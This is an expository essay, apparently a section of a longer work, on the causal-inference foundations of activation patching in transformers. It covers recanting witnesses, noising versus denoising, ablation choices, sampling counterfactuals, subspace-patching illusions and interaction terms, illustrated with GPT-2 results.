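1. For nearly every component of a transformer, the graph contains a recanting witness for the effect through that component.
2. If the graph contains a recanting witness, experimental data cannot identify the effect.
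3. A patching study has only experimental data.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat the recanting witness as a reason to suspect that noising fails to isolate a component's contribution. They then prove results about interaction, and don't draw the stronger conclusion that would follow, that patching cannot identify the effect through a component.

The paper's first proposition is that one denoising forward pass computes the path-specific effect for the graph in which the bypass arrows carry reference values. Blocking the bypass gives the output Φ(r', m), which is also the network's output in a denoising run. Noising is also exact, and yields the total effect minus a different path-specific effect, the one that leaves out M's arrow into the stream. The proposition therefore contradicts the conclusion above that the first of these effects cannot be computed.

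The first premise is true, apart from the exceptions, and the second is a theorem. The third is mistaken because the theorem is about researchers who see only how groups respond and don't know the functions, while someone who patches a network knows much more.

### Known functions and no hidden causes

Pearl defined path-specific effects for one individual at a time, and probabilities come in only when we average over individuals. His illustration happens to contain a witness. A treatment X affects Z and W, Z affects W, and both Z and W affect Y. The chosen path is X → Z → W → Y. Pearl noted that this effect is not identifiable even if every variable has its own independent background causes, and he left it to readers to find the general rule. Yet he could write down the answer for a single individual. With the background factors left out, and with a for treatment and a' for the reference,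 it is

f_Y(Z(a'), f_W(Z(a), a')) − Y(a').

Z appears twice, once under each treatment. In medicine the formula is of little use because nobody knows f_Y or f_W. In a network, the functions are the model's code and weights. The effect through M in the five-node network has the same form:

f_Y(R(a'), M(a), f_D(R(a'), M(a))) − Y(a').

*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026), a statistics paper, notes that effects with a recanting witness are not identifiable in general without stronger assumptions about how the data arise. Researchers don't need such assumptions for a network, because they can inspect the process that generates the data.

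A network also has no hidden causes, which would be enough on its own to remove the witness. The value of R depends only on the input, so we can drop R from the graph and write M as a function of the input and Y as a function of the input and M. This leaves the aspirin graph, which has no witness. The same step doesn't work for patients, because if we dropped pneumonia from the AZT graph, its hidden causes would still affect both antibiotics and survival. The effect would still be unidentifiable, but now because antibiotics and survival would form a district.

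Averaging over many prompts does not bring hidden causes back. The names and the sentence template differ from one IOI prompt to the next, and they influence R, M and Y together, much as a patient's constitution influences pneumonia, antibiotics and survival. But the experimenter wrote the prompts, and so can hold the template fixed within each pair, measure the effect, and then average over the pairs.

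### Two rounds with the same subject

Statisticians have a design for human subjects that closely resembles patching. Imai (2011), in *Causal Mechanisms*, a set of lecture slides, describes it as a *crossover design* with two rounds:

1. Assign the subject to a treatment and record the value of the mediator.
2. Switch the same subject to the opposite treatment, but fix the mediator at the value recorded in the first round.

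The second round reveals Y(a', M(a)) for that subject. Imai calls the design very powerful because it identifies mediation effects for each subject, not only on average. A variable like R causes no difficulty because it never has to take two values at once. It has its value under a in the first round, when the researcher records the mediator, and its value under a' in the second, when the researcher records the outcome. Denoising is this design with a clean run as the first round and a corrupted run as the second.

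With people, the design works only if the first round has no influence on the second. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) considers adapting the design to surveys in which people choose between profiles with varying attributes. It credits the design to Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto's *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (2013) and calls the assumption of no carry-over strong. Researchers could make the assumption more plausible by interviewing people again weeks later, at extra cost. A transformer needs no such interval, because its weights stay the same from one forward pass to the next and nothing from the clean run enters the corrupted run except the activations that the experimenter copies over.

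The design also works for the narrower question about M's direct path to Y. The experimenter runs the corrupted input with M set to its clean value of 2 and D held at its corrupted value of 4, and the output is 7, as in the table. Storing both values of M, then sending the clean one to Y and the corrupted one to D, gives the same result because D is the only other node that takes M as input.

Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen anticipated this kind of exception in 2014. They allow that one might construct the joint responses to two conflicting treatments for certain units, such as logic gates in a digital circuit, which are also what a transformer runs on.

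### The two-model example with full access

No experiment on groups could distinguish the two models that Avin and colleagues used in their proof, with average effects of 1/6 and zero. Suppose that the models are small networks and that the experimenter can set the background cause U, which is 1, 2 or 3, and the coin U_Y, which is 0 or 1. That makes six combinations. For each one, the experimenter does the following:

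1. Run the network without treatment, and save R(0) and the reference output Y(0).
2. Run it with treatment, and save R(1).
3. Compute the output again, sending R(1) to V and R(0) along the blocked arrow to Y.

If the coin is 1, the output is 1 in every run, so the path has no effect. If the coin is 0, the results are:

| U | Model 1: reference output | Model 1: patched output | Model 2: reference output | Model 2: patched output |
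|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In Model 1, the path changes the output in one of the six equally likely combinations, so its average effect is 1/6. In Model 2, it never changes the output, so its average effect is zero.

The experimenter also learns that the path matters only when U is 1 and the coin is 0, which an average would hide. Individual cases differ widely in real networks too. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that for 22 of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompt pairs was larger than the size of the average effect. With 1,000 pairs, they could still estimate the averages precisely. More runs can fix an imprecise estimate caused by too few prompts, but no amount of data can fix a lack of identifiability.

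### Path patching as a path-specific effect

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, make the link to Pearl explicit. In *path patching*, an experimenter changes a value only where chosen later components read it. Their running example is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, and a residual stream around each. With R for the stream after the first layer,

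R(x) = f₀(x) + x  and  Y(x) = f₁(R(x)) + R(x).

R feeds f₁ and also goes straight to the output. Suppose we want the effect of the input along the single path that runs through f₀ and then f₁. With a on that path and a' everywhere else, the output is

f₁(f₀(a) + a') + f₀(a') + a'.

R has two values in this expression, f₀(a) + a' where f₁ reads it and f₀(a') + a' where the output reads it. The first layer has two values as well, so both are recanting witnesses. Nothing prevents a computer from evaluating the expression, and the software does so by giving each reader its own copy of what it reads. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe the result as a deterministic version of Pearl's path-specific effect. (Strictly, it is the output under the modified equations, and Pearl's effect is the difference between that output and Y(a').)

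The dispute over cross-world quantities also matters much less here. Robins and colleagues propose splitting the treatment, which failed for smokers when both parts of the treatment affected exercise, but a programmer can split any node in a network. Anyone with the weights can also reproduce the output under a patch, so that output is an observation about one run of a modified program rather than a claim about two incompatible worlds.

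Patching requires access to the model's internals, so someone who can only send prompts to a company's model and read its answers can't do it. For someone with access, a recanting witness is no reason to doubt that a patching experiment measures the quantity it defines.

That quantity may not answer the experimenter's question, even when every weight in the network is known. For M in the five-node network, the exact effects are 6 for denoising, 8 for noising and 1 along the direct path. The denoising and noising effects differ because M's influence on the output depends on what the bypass carries. In both patched runs, D receives a total of 3, although the clean and corrupted inputs give it 4 and 2. If no input ever gives D a total of 3, its response may be a poor guide to what it does in ordinary use.

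## Replacement values, random sampling and states no input produces

A patching experiment gives exact results because the experimenter can run both prompts of a pair and get the same values every time. Many experiments lose part of this advantage because they overwrite a component with an average or random value instead of its value on the paired prompt, or because the model samples text before it answers. Even with a paired prompt and no randomness, a patch can put the network into a state that no input would produce.

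### Replacements from a population

To *ablate* a component is to overwrite its output so that it no longer carries information about the prompt. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare several ways of doing this:

- *Zero ablation* sets the output to zero.
- *Mean ablation* sets it to the component's average output over the task's prompts.
- *Resample ablation* uses the component's output on another prompt, chosen at random.
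- *Optimal ablation*, their own proposal, uses whichever constant keeps the model's predictions closest, on average, to the original ones.

In all four, the replacement is independent of the prompt. Adding noise to a component's own output removes only some of the information. So does patching in a value from a paired prompt, which usually shares most of its words with the original.

These methods measure different quantities, so the choice between them affects the answer. The choice is not an identification problem, because anyone with the weights can compute all of these quantities. An ablation deletes information that later components need, but it can also give them false information, which Li and Janson call "spoofing". The model may then process the prompt as if it were a different one, or the false information may contradict the other activations and disrupt later layers.

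For the median component on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 11% as much as zero ablation. By construction, the optimal constant can't do worse than the others, so only the size of the gap is informative. Since all four methods delete the same information, Li and Janson attribute the gap to spoofing. Optimal ablation's ranking of components was also the closest to paired patching's, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

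Statisticians use random replacements for a different reason. When a recanting witness prevents them from identifying the average of Y(a, M(a')), they can still estimate the average outcome if each patient receives a mediator value drawn at random from the values that similar patients would have under a'. Write G(a') for such a draw. The *randomised interventional indirect effect* is the average of

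Y(a, G(a)) − Y(a, G(a')).

Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, objects that this can differ from zero even when the mediator transmits no effect in anyone. The objection is easy to reproduce with prompts. Suppose a task has two equally common kinds of prompt:

| | Kind 1 | Kind 2 |
|---|---|---|
| M on the clean input | 1 | 0 |
| M on the corrupted input | 0 | 0 |
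| Output | 0, whatever M is | equal to M |

Paired patching gives an effect of zero on every prompt. For kind 1 the output ignores M, and for kind 2 M never changes. With random draws from the whole set of prompts, the calculation goes as follows:

1. M is 1 on half of the clean inputs, so G(a) is 1 with probability 1/2. M is 0 on every corrupted input, so G(a') is always 0.
2. The draw matters only for kind 2, which is half of the prompts. There, G(a) makes the output 1 half of the time.
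3. Y(a, G(a)) therefore averages 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25, and Y(a, G(a')) averages 0.

The randomised effect is 0.25 because the draws take a change that occurs in one kind of prompt and insert it into the other kind, where the output depends on it. Resample ablation does the same, raising the average output on the clean prompts from 0 to 0.25. This increase is a fair measure of how sensitive the model is to M, but not of what M transmits from the input.

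Miles proves that the randomised effect can come arbitrarily close to 1/4 or −1/4 in such cases. Tyler VanderWeele and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen had argued that such cases would be extremely unusual, because no one whose mediator changes could have an outcome that responds to it. Miles answers that ruling them out requires a further assumption. Even with that assumption, the individual effects can all have the same sign while the randomised effect has the opposite one. With a network, the experimenter can avoid the problem by using the paired value. In this example, drawing replacements only from prompts of the same kind also works.

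### Recanting twins

Vo, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Recanting twins*, randomise the witness instead of the mediator. A "recanting twin" is a witness value drawn at random from people with the same recorded characteristics. Where the witness would need two values at once, one route uses the person's own value and the other uses the twin. For example, to measure the path from the treatment through the witness and then the mediator, the mediator responds to the person's own witness value, while the outcome responds directly to the twin.

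The total effect then splits into one effect for each path, plus a term that reflects the presence of the witness. If every individual has a break somewhere along a path, that path's effect is zero, so the method gives the right answer in cases like Miles's.

Liu, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *General targeted machine learning for modern causal mediation analysis*, compare six definitions of mediated effects and state that recanting-twin effects have the same sign as natural path-specific effects. According to *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, this is true if the path changes everyone's outcome in the same direction, but often false otherwise. The latter paper simulates 320 combinations of parameters. In its four scenarios with a continuous mediator, the four paths ranked differently under the two definitions in 37.5% to 59.7% of settings,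 and the effect along the path through witness and mediator had opposite signs in 18.4% to 36.7%.

Disagreements over ranking became more common as the correlation between the witness's values with and without treatment became more negative. This correlation cannot be estimated from any data on patients. The recanting-twin effect is −1/18 in both of the models that Avin and colleagues used in their proof, although the path-specific effect is 1/6 in one model and zero in the other.

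Effects defined with recanting twins are a different estimand, which statisticians adopt because they can't identify the original path-specific effect. Someone patching a network doesn't need a twin, because they can save both of the witness's values for every prompt.

### When the model samples text

Sampling brings back the original problem. A language model usually writes by computing a probability for every possible next token, drawing one at random, adding it to the text and repeating. The patching studies described so far avoid the random draw by reading the scores for a single next token. But if a model writes out reasoning before it answers, and the patched component is active while it writes, then the text lies between the component and the outcome, and the random draws are a hidden cause of the text.

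Average effects of patching the component are still easy to estimate by running the patched model many times. But the probabilities don't determine how the draws under two inputs are related. Say the model's first word is "yes" with probability 1/3 on the clean input and 2/3 on the corrupted one, and otherwise "no". The share of cases in which both draws are "no" could be anything from zero to a third, as with the witness in Avin and colleagues' two models. This matters if an experimenter wants some later components to read the clean text while others read the corrupted text, or asks how one particular response would have changed.

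The joint behaviour depends on how the sampling program uses random numbers. One method draws a number u between 0 and 1, lays the tokens' probabilities end to end, and picks the token whose interval contains u. If both runs use the same random seed, they get the same u. Another method, *Gumbel-max sampling*, adds a separate random number from the Gumbel distribution to each token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest sum. This selects each token with the correct probability, and the experimenter can reuse the same random numbers in both runs.

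Suppose the next word is "red" or "green" with equal probability on the clean input, and "green" or "blue" with equal probability on the corrupted input. How often is it "green" in both runs?

| Sampling method | "Green" in both runs |
|---|---|
| Separate random numbers | 1/4 |
| Shared u, tokens in the order red, green, blue | never |
| Shared u, tokens in the order green, red, blue | 1/2 |
| Shared Gumbel noise | 1/3 |

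With the order red, green, blue, a u below 1/2 gives "red" in the first run and "green" in the second, and a u above 1/2 gives "green" in the first and "blue" in the second. With Gumbel noise, both runs give "green" only if its random number is the largest of the three. All four methods reproduce the probabilities in each run exactly, so we could not distinguish them using text sampled from separate runs, however much we sampled.

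*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) treats Gumbel noise as the background factors U in the causal model. Given an existing text, the algorithm infers noise values that could have produced it, then reuses them after an intervention on the model. This gives the text that the altered model would have written with the same noise values. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the idea to student writing and uses the inferred noise to control how closely new text resembles a reference text.

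Gumbel noise has the advantage that the order of the vocabulary doesn't matter, but using it is still a convention, because the model's probabilities are equally compatible with the alternatives. Running the sampler shows exactly what that program would have written, but the answer depends partly on the sampler. This ambiguity doesn't arise for a model that always picks the most probable token.

### States that no input produces

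A *hybrid state* is a combination of activations from different runs that no single input produces, such as the mixture that gave D a total of 3 in the five-node network. Li and Janson's spoofing includes such cases. The experimenter measures the patched output exactly, so hybrid states don't cause a failure of identification. But the network's response to a hybrid state may not be evidence of how it works on ordinary inputs.

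An early version of this worry was about corrupting prompts with random noise. In Zhang and Nanda's IOI experiments, one of the first-layer heads that detect repeated names appeared to hurt the model's performance when noise was used, although the head normally helps. They found that under noise the head largely stopped attending to the earlier occurrence of the name. They recommend replacing tokens instead, which avoids this problem, but the patched run still mixes activations from two sentences.

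Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that mixing coordinates from different natural states can easily produce a state outside the natural range. Suppose that a network's natural states fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of one state with the vertical coordinate of another can give a point as far as r√2 from the centre. They prove that something similar happens with almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes. Patching a whole component also mixes two coordinates, the bypass and the component's output. The natural states form a box only if every value of the bypass can occur with every output of the component.

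Leaving the natural range does no harm if later layers ignore the difference. It can mislead if it activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway. In a small network of theirs, one unit computes

max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄).

The states for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the states for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit is zero on all four. To turn B into A, a researcher might add the difference between the two class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B state then becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), the unit rises to 0.5, and the network outputs A. The two units that recognise class A on ordinary inputs stay at zero. The experiment seems to confirm that the added direction represents the class, but the output changes because of a unit that ordinary inputs never activate.

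Grant and colleagues also tested three common interventions on real models: adding average differences, swapping learned subspaces, and replacing states with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder (a second network that breaks activations into separate features). All three moved states measurably away from their natural distribution. Grant and colleagues point out that this doesn't refute the studies that used these interventions, because the harm depends on the claim being made. A hidden pathway is a bigger problem for an account of how a model normally reaches an answer than for a claim that some intervention can change the answer.

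### Patching one direction inside a component

The best-documented dispute about such states concerns *subspace patching*, which replaces only part of a component's activation vector. Given a direction v of length 1, the experimenter replaces the vector's projection onto v with its value on another prompt and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) trains v until patching along it has the intended effect on the output.

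In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024), Makelov, Lange and colleagues used DAS on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Their paired prompts differed only in the order of the first two names, as in "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a book to". They were looking for the direction that determines whether the name mover heads avoid the first name or the second. Patching only this signal from one prompt into the other should switch the model's answer from "Mary" to "John".

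They trained one direction in the MLP of layer 8 and another in the residual stream after that layer, both at the last token. They measured how much of the original logit difference between the names each patch removed, with 0% for no effect and more than 100% for a reversal on average. They also counted how often the patch reversed the model's preference. For each direction, they then removed the part that the next weight matrix cannot read. (For the stream, they used the name movers' query weights as a proxy.)

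| Patch | Logit difference removed | Preference reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, unread part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream at the last token | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, unread part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the preference for "Mary", but patching one direction inside it removed nearly half of that preference. Most of this reduction depended on a part of the direction that does not affect the output by itself.

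Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show how this can happen with a component that outputs two numbers. Suppose it outputs (1, 0) on one prompt and (0, 0) on the other, and later layers read only the second number. Copying the whole vector changes nothing that later layers read. But if v points halfway between the axes, patching from (1, 0) into (0, 0) along v produces (1/2, 1/2), so the second number is now 1/2 although it is 0 on both prompts. This happens because v mixes the first number, which varies but isn't read, with the second, which is read but doesn't vary. Miles's example combines the same two properties, but across different prompts instead of different directions.

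Makelov and colleagues call the result an illusion because the patch activates a pathway that is dormant on ordinary inputs. They found the same illusion in factual recall in GPT-2 XL, using 40 pairs of facts. Patching learned directions in the MLPs changed the model's answer, while patching the whole MLP had a negligible effect. In the IOI setting, they even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They recommend working in the residual stream, where no earlier component can send its signal around the patch at that position. They also recommend checking a direction by more than its effect on the output.

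Wu and colleagues disputed this interpretation in 2024. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, Wu's group would read well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". The two sides disagree about whether an explanation of the model should include a capacity that ordinary inputs never use. It is hard to believe that the model learned a direction that works in an MLP with random weights, but a dormant pathway in a trained network could matter to someone who wants to steer it.

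### The whole state as a reference

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose comparing every learned effect with the effect of copying the whole state at the same place, which involves no training. They define a *complete cut* as a place that no path goes around. This is either the residual stream at every token position after one layer, for prompts of equal length, or the last layer's output at the final token. Patching a complete cut therefore gives exactly the total effect, so the right answer there is known in advance.

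The effect of a learned direction at a complete cut can still exceed the total effect. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole state, so one part's effect can exceed the total only if the rest has an effect of the opposite sign. In the two-number example, the direction v contributes 1/2 and the perpendicular direction contributes −1/2.

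Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They first trained DAS with its usual objective, which rewards making the other prompt's answer more probable. At the last layer's output, the median learned effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times the total effect, depending on the model. When they instead trained DAS to match the total effect, the learned effect was typically within about 3% of it, so most of the excess came from the training objective.

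The same thing happened inside the six smallest models, at 16,489 of the 18,221 places they tested. For a film review in one model, copying the whole state at the verb "cherished" in layer 10 produced about 0.1 of the total effect, while the learned direction produced 0.86. These were states of the residual stream, so following Makelov and colleagues' advice to work there is not enough to prevent inflated effects. The size of a learned effect depends partly on the method, so it is a different estimand from the effect of the whole component. Even a large learned effect does not show that the model uses that direction without other evidence.

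However, a direction isn't proven illusory just because patching it has a larger effect than patching the whole state. Patching Makelov and colleagues' direction in the residual stream had a larger effect than patching the whole stream at that position, but the direction passed their other checks. For example, the S-inhibition heads write to it, as expected from the known circuit.

Their experiment also shows that a hybrid state can be informative. The correct answer to both prompts in a pair is "Mary", so copying the stream at every position should hardly change the model's preference. Copying it at the last position alone reversed the preference in 54.8% of cases. The patched run combines the names in one order with a signal meant for the other order, which no ordinary prompt does, and this conflict causes the reversal that reveals the signal.

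Patching a complete cut avoids hybrid states, but for a given pair of prompts it gives the same total effect at every layer, so it can't show where in the network a computation happens. To locate a computation, an experimenter has to patch some of the state and leave the rest, and the result can then depend on how the patched and unpatched parts combine.

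## Interaction between a component and the paths around it

An experimenter who runs all four forward passes can measure how the patched and unpatched parts combine. As before, r and m are the clean values of the bypass and the component, r' and m' are the corrupted ones, and Φ gives the output. The two effects of a component are

- noising effect = Φ(r, m) − Φ(r, m')
- denoising effect = Φ(r', m) − Φ(r', m')

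Both compare the component's clean value with its corrupted one. They differ only in the bypass, which is clean in the first line and corrupted in the second. The *interaction term*, INT, is the first effect minus the second:

INT = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a', M(a)) + Y(a').

It follows that

noising effect = denoising effect + INT.

The total effect splits in a similar way. The *pure direct effect*, Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a'), is the effect of changing the bypass while the component keeps its corrupted value. Adding the noising effect gives Y(a) − Y(a'), so

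total effect = denoising effect + pure direct effect + INT.

In the five-node network, the clean run gave 20, the corrupted run 6, and the two patched runs 12 each. The denoising effect is 6, the pure direct effect is 6 and INT is 2, which add up to the total effect of 14.

The formula for INT is symmetric in the component and the bypass, so INT is also the amount by which the bypass matters more when the component has its clean value. A large INT is therefore a property of the component and the rest of the network together.

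Vaidyanathan and colleagues take the term from epidemiology, where it is called *mediated interaction*. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the same four-term formula as part of a finer, four-way split that Tyler VanderWeele proposed. The four-way split divides the pure direct effect into the treatment's effect with the mediator fixed at a chosen level and a "reference interaction", which corrects for the difference between that level and the mediator's untreated value. The correction is zero if the chosen level is the untreated value. This is the case when a component is patched to its corrupted value, so three parts are enough. Fixing the component at zero instead would require the fourth part.

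### Distance and curvature

Later layers receive only the sum z = r + m, so we can also write the output as a function Ψ(z). The four passes then evaluate Ψ at the corners of a parallelogram. One corner is the corrupted state, and the sides are

δ_M = m − m'  and  δ_B = r − r',

the changes in the component and in the bypass. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that if Ψ is smooth enough to have continuous second derivatives, then

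INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B.

Here H̄ is the Hessian of Ψ, the matrix of its second derivatives, averaged over the parallelogram. The proof uses the fundamental theorem of calculus twice. The noising effect is the integral of the slope of Ψ along the edge of the parallelogram where the bypass is clean, and the denoising effect is the same integral along the opposite edge, where the bypass is corrupted. INT is the difference between the two effects, so it depends on how much the slope changes from one edge to the other, which the second derivatives measure.

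An upper limit on the size of INT follows:

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × max ‖∇²Ψ(z)‖.

The first factor is how far the component's output moves between the two prompts, and the second is how far the bypass moves. The third is the sharpest curvature of Ψ in any direction, at any point of the parallelogram. If any of the three is zero, so is INT. The third is zero when the later layers compute an *affine* function of the stream, meaning a linear function plus a constant.

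In the five-node network, Ψ(z) = z + z², whose second derivative is 2 everywhere. Both sides of the parallelogram have length 1, so the formula gives INT = 1 × 2 × 1 = 2, as before. With only one number in the stream, the bound is exact. In a real model the stream has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and INT can be far below the bound because the strongest curvature may lie in directions that neither change involves. Even if the later layers are strongly curved, INT is zero when the effects of the two changes add. This would happen, for example, if one later component read only the change in M, another read only the change in the bypass, and the output were the sum of the two components.

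The curvature comes from the nonlinear steps in a transformer, such as the softmax that sets attention weights, the activation functions in MLPs and the normalisation of the stream before each component. The choice of Y can add more curvature. Suppose the logit difference between two names is 0 on the corrupted prompt, and restoring the component and restoring the bypass each add 2, so the clean value is 4. With the logit difference as Y, INT is zero. If Y is instead the probability of the right name, given that the model picks one of the two, the four outputs are 0.50, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98, and INT is −0.28. We may therefore learn little about the network's internal workings from an interaction measured in probabilities.

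The formula also explains why noising and denoising should agree when the two prompts are close. If we halve both distances and the curvature stays about the same, INT falls to about a quarter, while the two effects fall only to about half. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked part of this in GPT-2 small by gradually moving the patched activation of six IOI heads from its clean value to its corrupted one. The size of INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance, as the formula predicts if the average curvature changes little along the way.

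### How much the two effects differ in practice

To find out how often the choice of experiment matters, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in a model by average noising effect and again by average denoising effect. They ran every patch exactly instead of using the faster approximations based on gradients. They then calculated the Spearman rank correlation between the two lists, which is 1 if the order is identical and about 0 if the lists are unrelated. For GPT-2 small, the results were:

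| Task | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.996 |
| IOI, names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | 0.513 |
| IOI, all names replaced | 0.509 |

In the Greater-Than task, the model reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32. The correlation fell further in some larger models. It was 0.15 in GPT-2 medium for IOI with all names replaced, and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL for Greater-Than.

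Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to how similar the prompts are. The agreement task changes one word between singular and plural, while replacing every name in an IOI prompt changes much more. They explain Vig and colleagues' result the same way: the two effects were nearly equal on a dataset where the only edit was from "she" to "he".

The number of changed words is only a rough guide, though, because the formula uses distances between activations, and a small edit to the text can change activations a lot. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' case study, the corrupted Greater-Than prompt changes only the last two digits of the first year, to 01, yet the correlation for that task is barely higher than the one for IOI with all names replaced.

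A rank correlation also gives every head equal weight, including those that do almost nothing. With all names replaced, the 105 heads ranked 19th to 123rd by denoising effect have average effects between −0.008 and 0.020. Much of the disagreement is about the order of these heads, which hardly matters. But the top of the list also differs, with only four heads in the top ten on both measures.

The table below gives averages for individual heads over 1,000 IOI prompt pairs with all names replaced. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero.

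| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Noising effect | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 |
| L0H1 | Duplicate token | −0.142 | 0.181 | 0.322 |
| L0H10 | Duplicate token | −0.012 | 0.172 | 0.184 |

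The 95% confidence intervals extend at most 0.073 either side of these averages, so the differences are not sampling noise.

The corrupted prompt is about other people, so nothing else in that run promotes "Mary" over "John", and restoring L9H9 raises the logit difference by more than 2.5. In the clean run, other heads also promote "Mary", and some later heads change their output when L9H9 is corrupted, so corrupting it lowers the logit difference by only about 0.3. Noising the name mover L9H6 raises the logit difference, which taken alone would suggest that the head hurts performance.

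L5H5 shows the opposite pattern. In the clean run, corrupting its signal that a name has occurred before lowers the logit difference by more than 1. Restoring the signal in a sentence about Alice, Bob and Charlie hardly changes the logit difference, because the name movers have no "Mary" to copy. Of the 144 heads, L5H5 ranks second by noising effect and nineteenth by denoising effect, while L9H9 ranks twelfth and first.

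Interaction is much rarer in the artificial models that researchers use to test interpretability methods. Tracr compiles a human-written program into transformer weights, so the correct explanation of the model is known in advance. In 99 of 129 Tracr programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found INT to be below 0.00001 in magnitude for every component and every pair of inputs. Tracr stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. INT can therefore arise only if an operation that reads the patched component also reads something else that differs between the inputs, as when it compares two counts. So a method that works well on compiled models may never have been tested on the interactions that are common in trained ones.

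### Interaction and the recanting witness are independent

Interaction and a recanting witness can each occur in a network without the other, as the four small examples below show. This needs showing because Vaidyanathan and colleagues introduce interaction by way of the recanting witness, which might suggest that one causes the other. In each example, the input A is 1 when clean and 0 when corrupted, and M is the patched component.

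| | Equations | Recanting witness | INT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M = A, Y = A + M | none | 0 |
| 2 | M = A, Y = A × M | none | 1 |
| 3 | R = A, M = R, Y = R + M | R | 0 |
| 4 | R = A, M = R, Y = R × M | R | 1 |

The second network has an interaction because the output is 1 only when A and M are both 1. Restoring either M or the bypass alone does nothing, but restoring both produces the whole effect. There is no recanting witness because the bypass branches off at the input itself. Pearl's imagined case of a patient for whom the drug works only with aspirin has the same structure.

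The third network is a linear kite with R as the witness. Restoring M adds 1 to the output regardless of what R contributes through the other path, so noising and denoising measure the same effect.

In a trained model, the first-layer heads L0H1 and L0H10 have no recanting witness because they share only the input with their bypass, yet their INT values are 0.322 and 0.184. Compiled Tracr models have a residual stream like any other transformer, so patching a component above the first layer generally involves a witness, but INT is zero in most of the programs.

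The derivation of INT doesn't involve a witness either. It requires only that the output be a function of the component and everything that goes around it. An experimenter therefore can't infer the size of the interaction from finding a witness in the graph, or rule out an interaction by showing that there is no witness. They have to run the fourth forward pass to measure it.

### Whether the denoising effect is purer

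Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect "pure" because it equals the path-specific effect with the bypass blocked. On this view, noising gives a contaminated measure of the effect researchers want to know.

The algebra is correct, but it depends on which prompt supplies the reference values on the blocked arrows. If the corrupted prompt is the reference, the effect through M is

Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a'),

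which is the denoising effect. Now let the clean prompt be the reference and consider the change from clean to corrupted. The blocked bypass carries clean values, M takes its corrupted value, and the effect through M is

Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a).

This is the noising effect with its sign reversed. It satisfies the same definition as the denoising effect, with the same chosen paths and blocked arrows, so it is equally path-specific.

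In a linear system, the size of the effect does not depend on the choice of reference, because reversing a change only reverses the sign of its effect.

Swapping the two prompts leaves INT unchanged, since its formula contains Y(a) and Y(a') with the same sign and the two patched outputs with the same sign. One can therefore rearrange the earlier equation to read

denoising effect = noising effect − INT

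and call the denoising effect the contaminated one. For L9H9, that gives 2.575 = 0.294 + 2.281. INT is a difference between two path-specific effects and has no path of its own, so neither experiment can be said to have removed it from the path through M.

The history of the word "pure" makes it sound stronger than it is. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Greenland introduced the "pure direct effect" in 1992 to describe how much of the benefit of quitting smoking does not come through high blood pressure, and Pearl later renamed it the "natural" direct effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* defines a "pure" and a "total" version of both the direct and the indirect effect. It counts both versions of the indirect effect as mediated because in each, the exposure changes the outcome only by changing the mediator.

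In medicine, there is often a good reason to use one condition as the reference, because not taking a drug is the normal state. Two prompts seldom differ in that way. When an experimenter swaps "Mary" and "John", either sentence could serve as the clean one. Replacing all the names is less symmetrical, since only the clean prompt repeats a name, but the corrupted prompt is still an ordinary sentence and not an absence of input.

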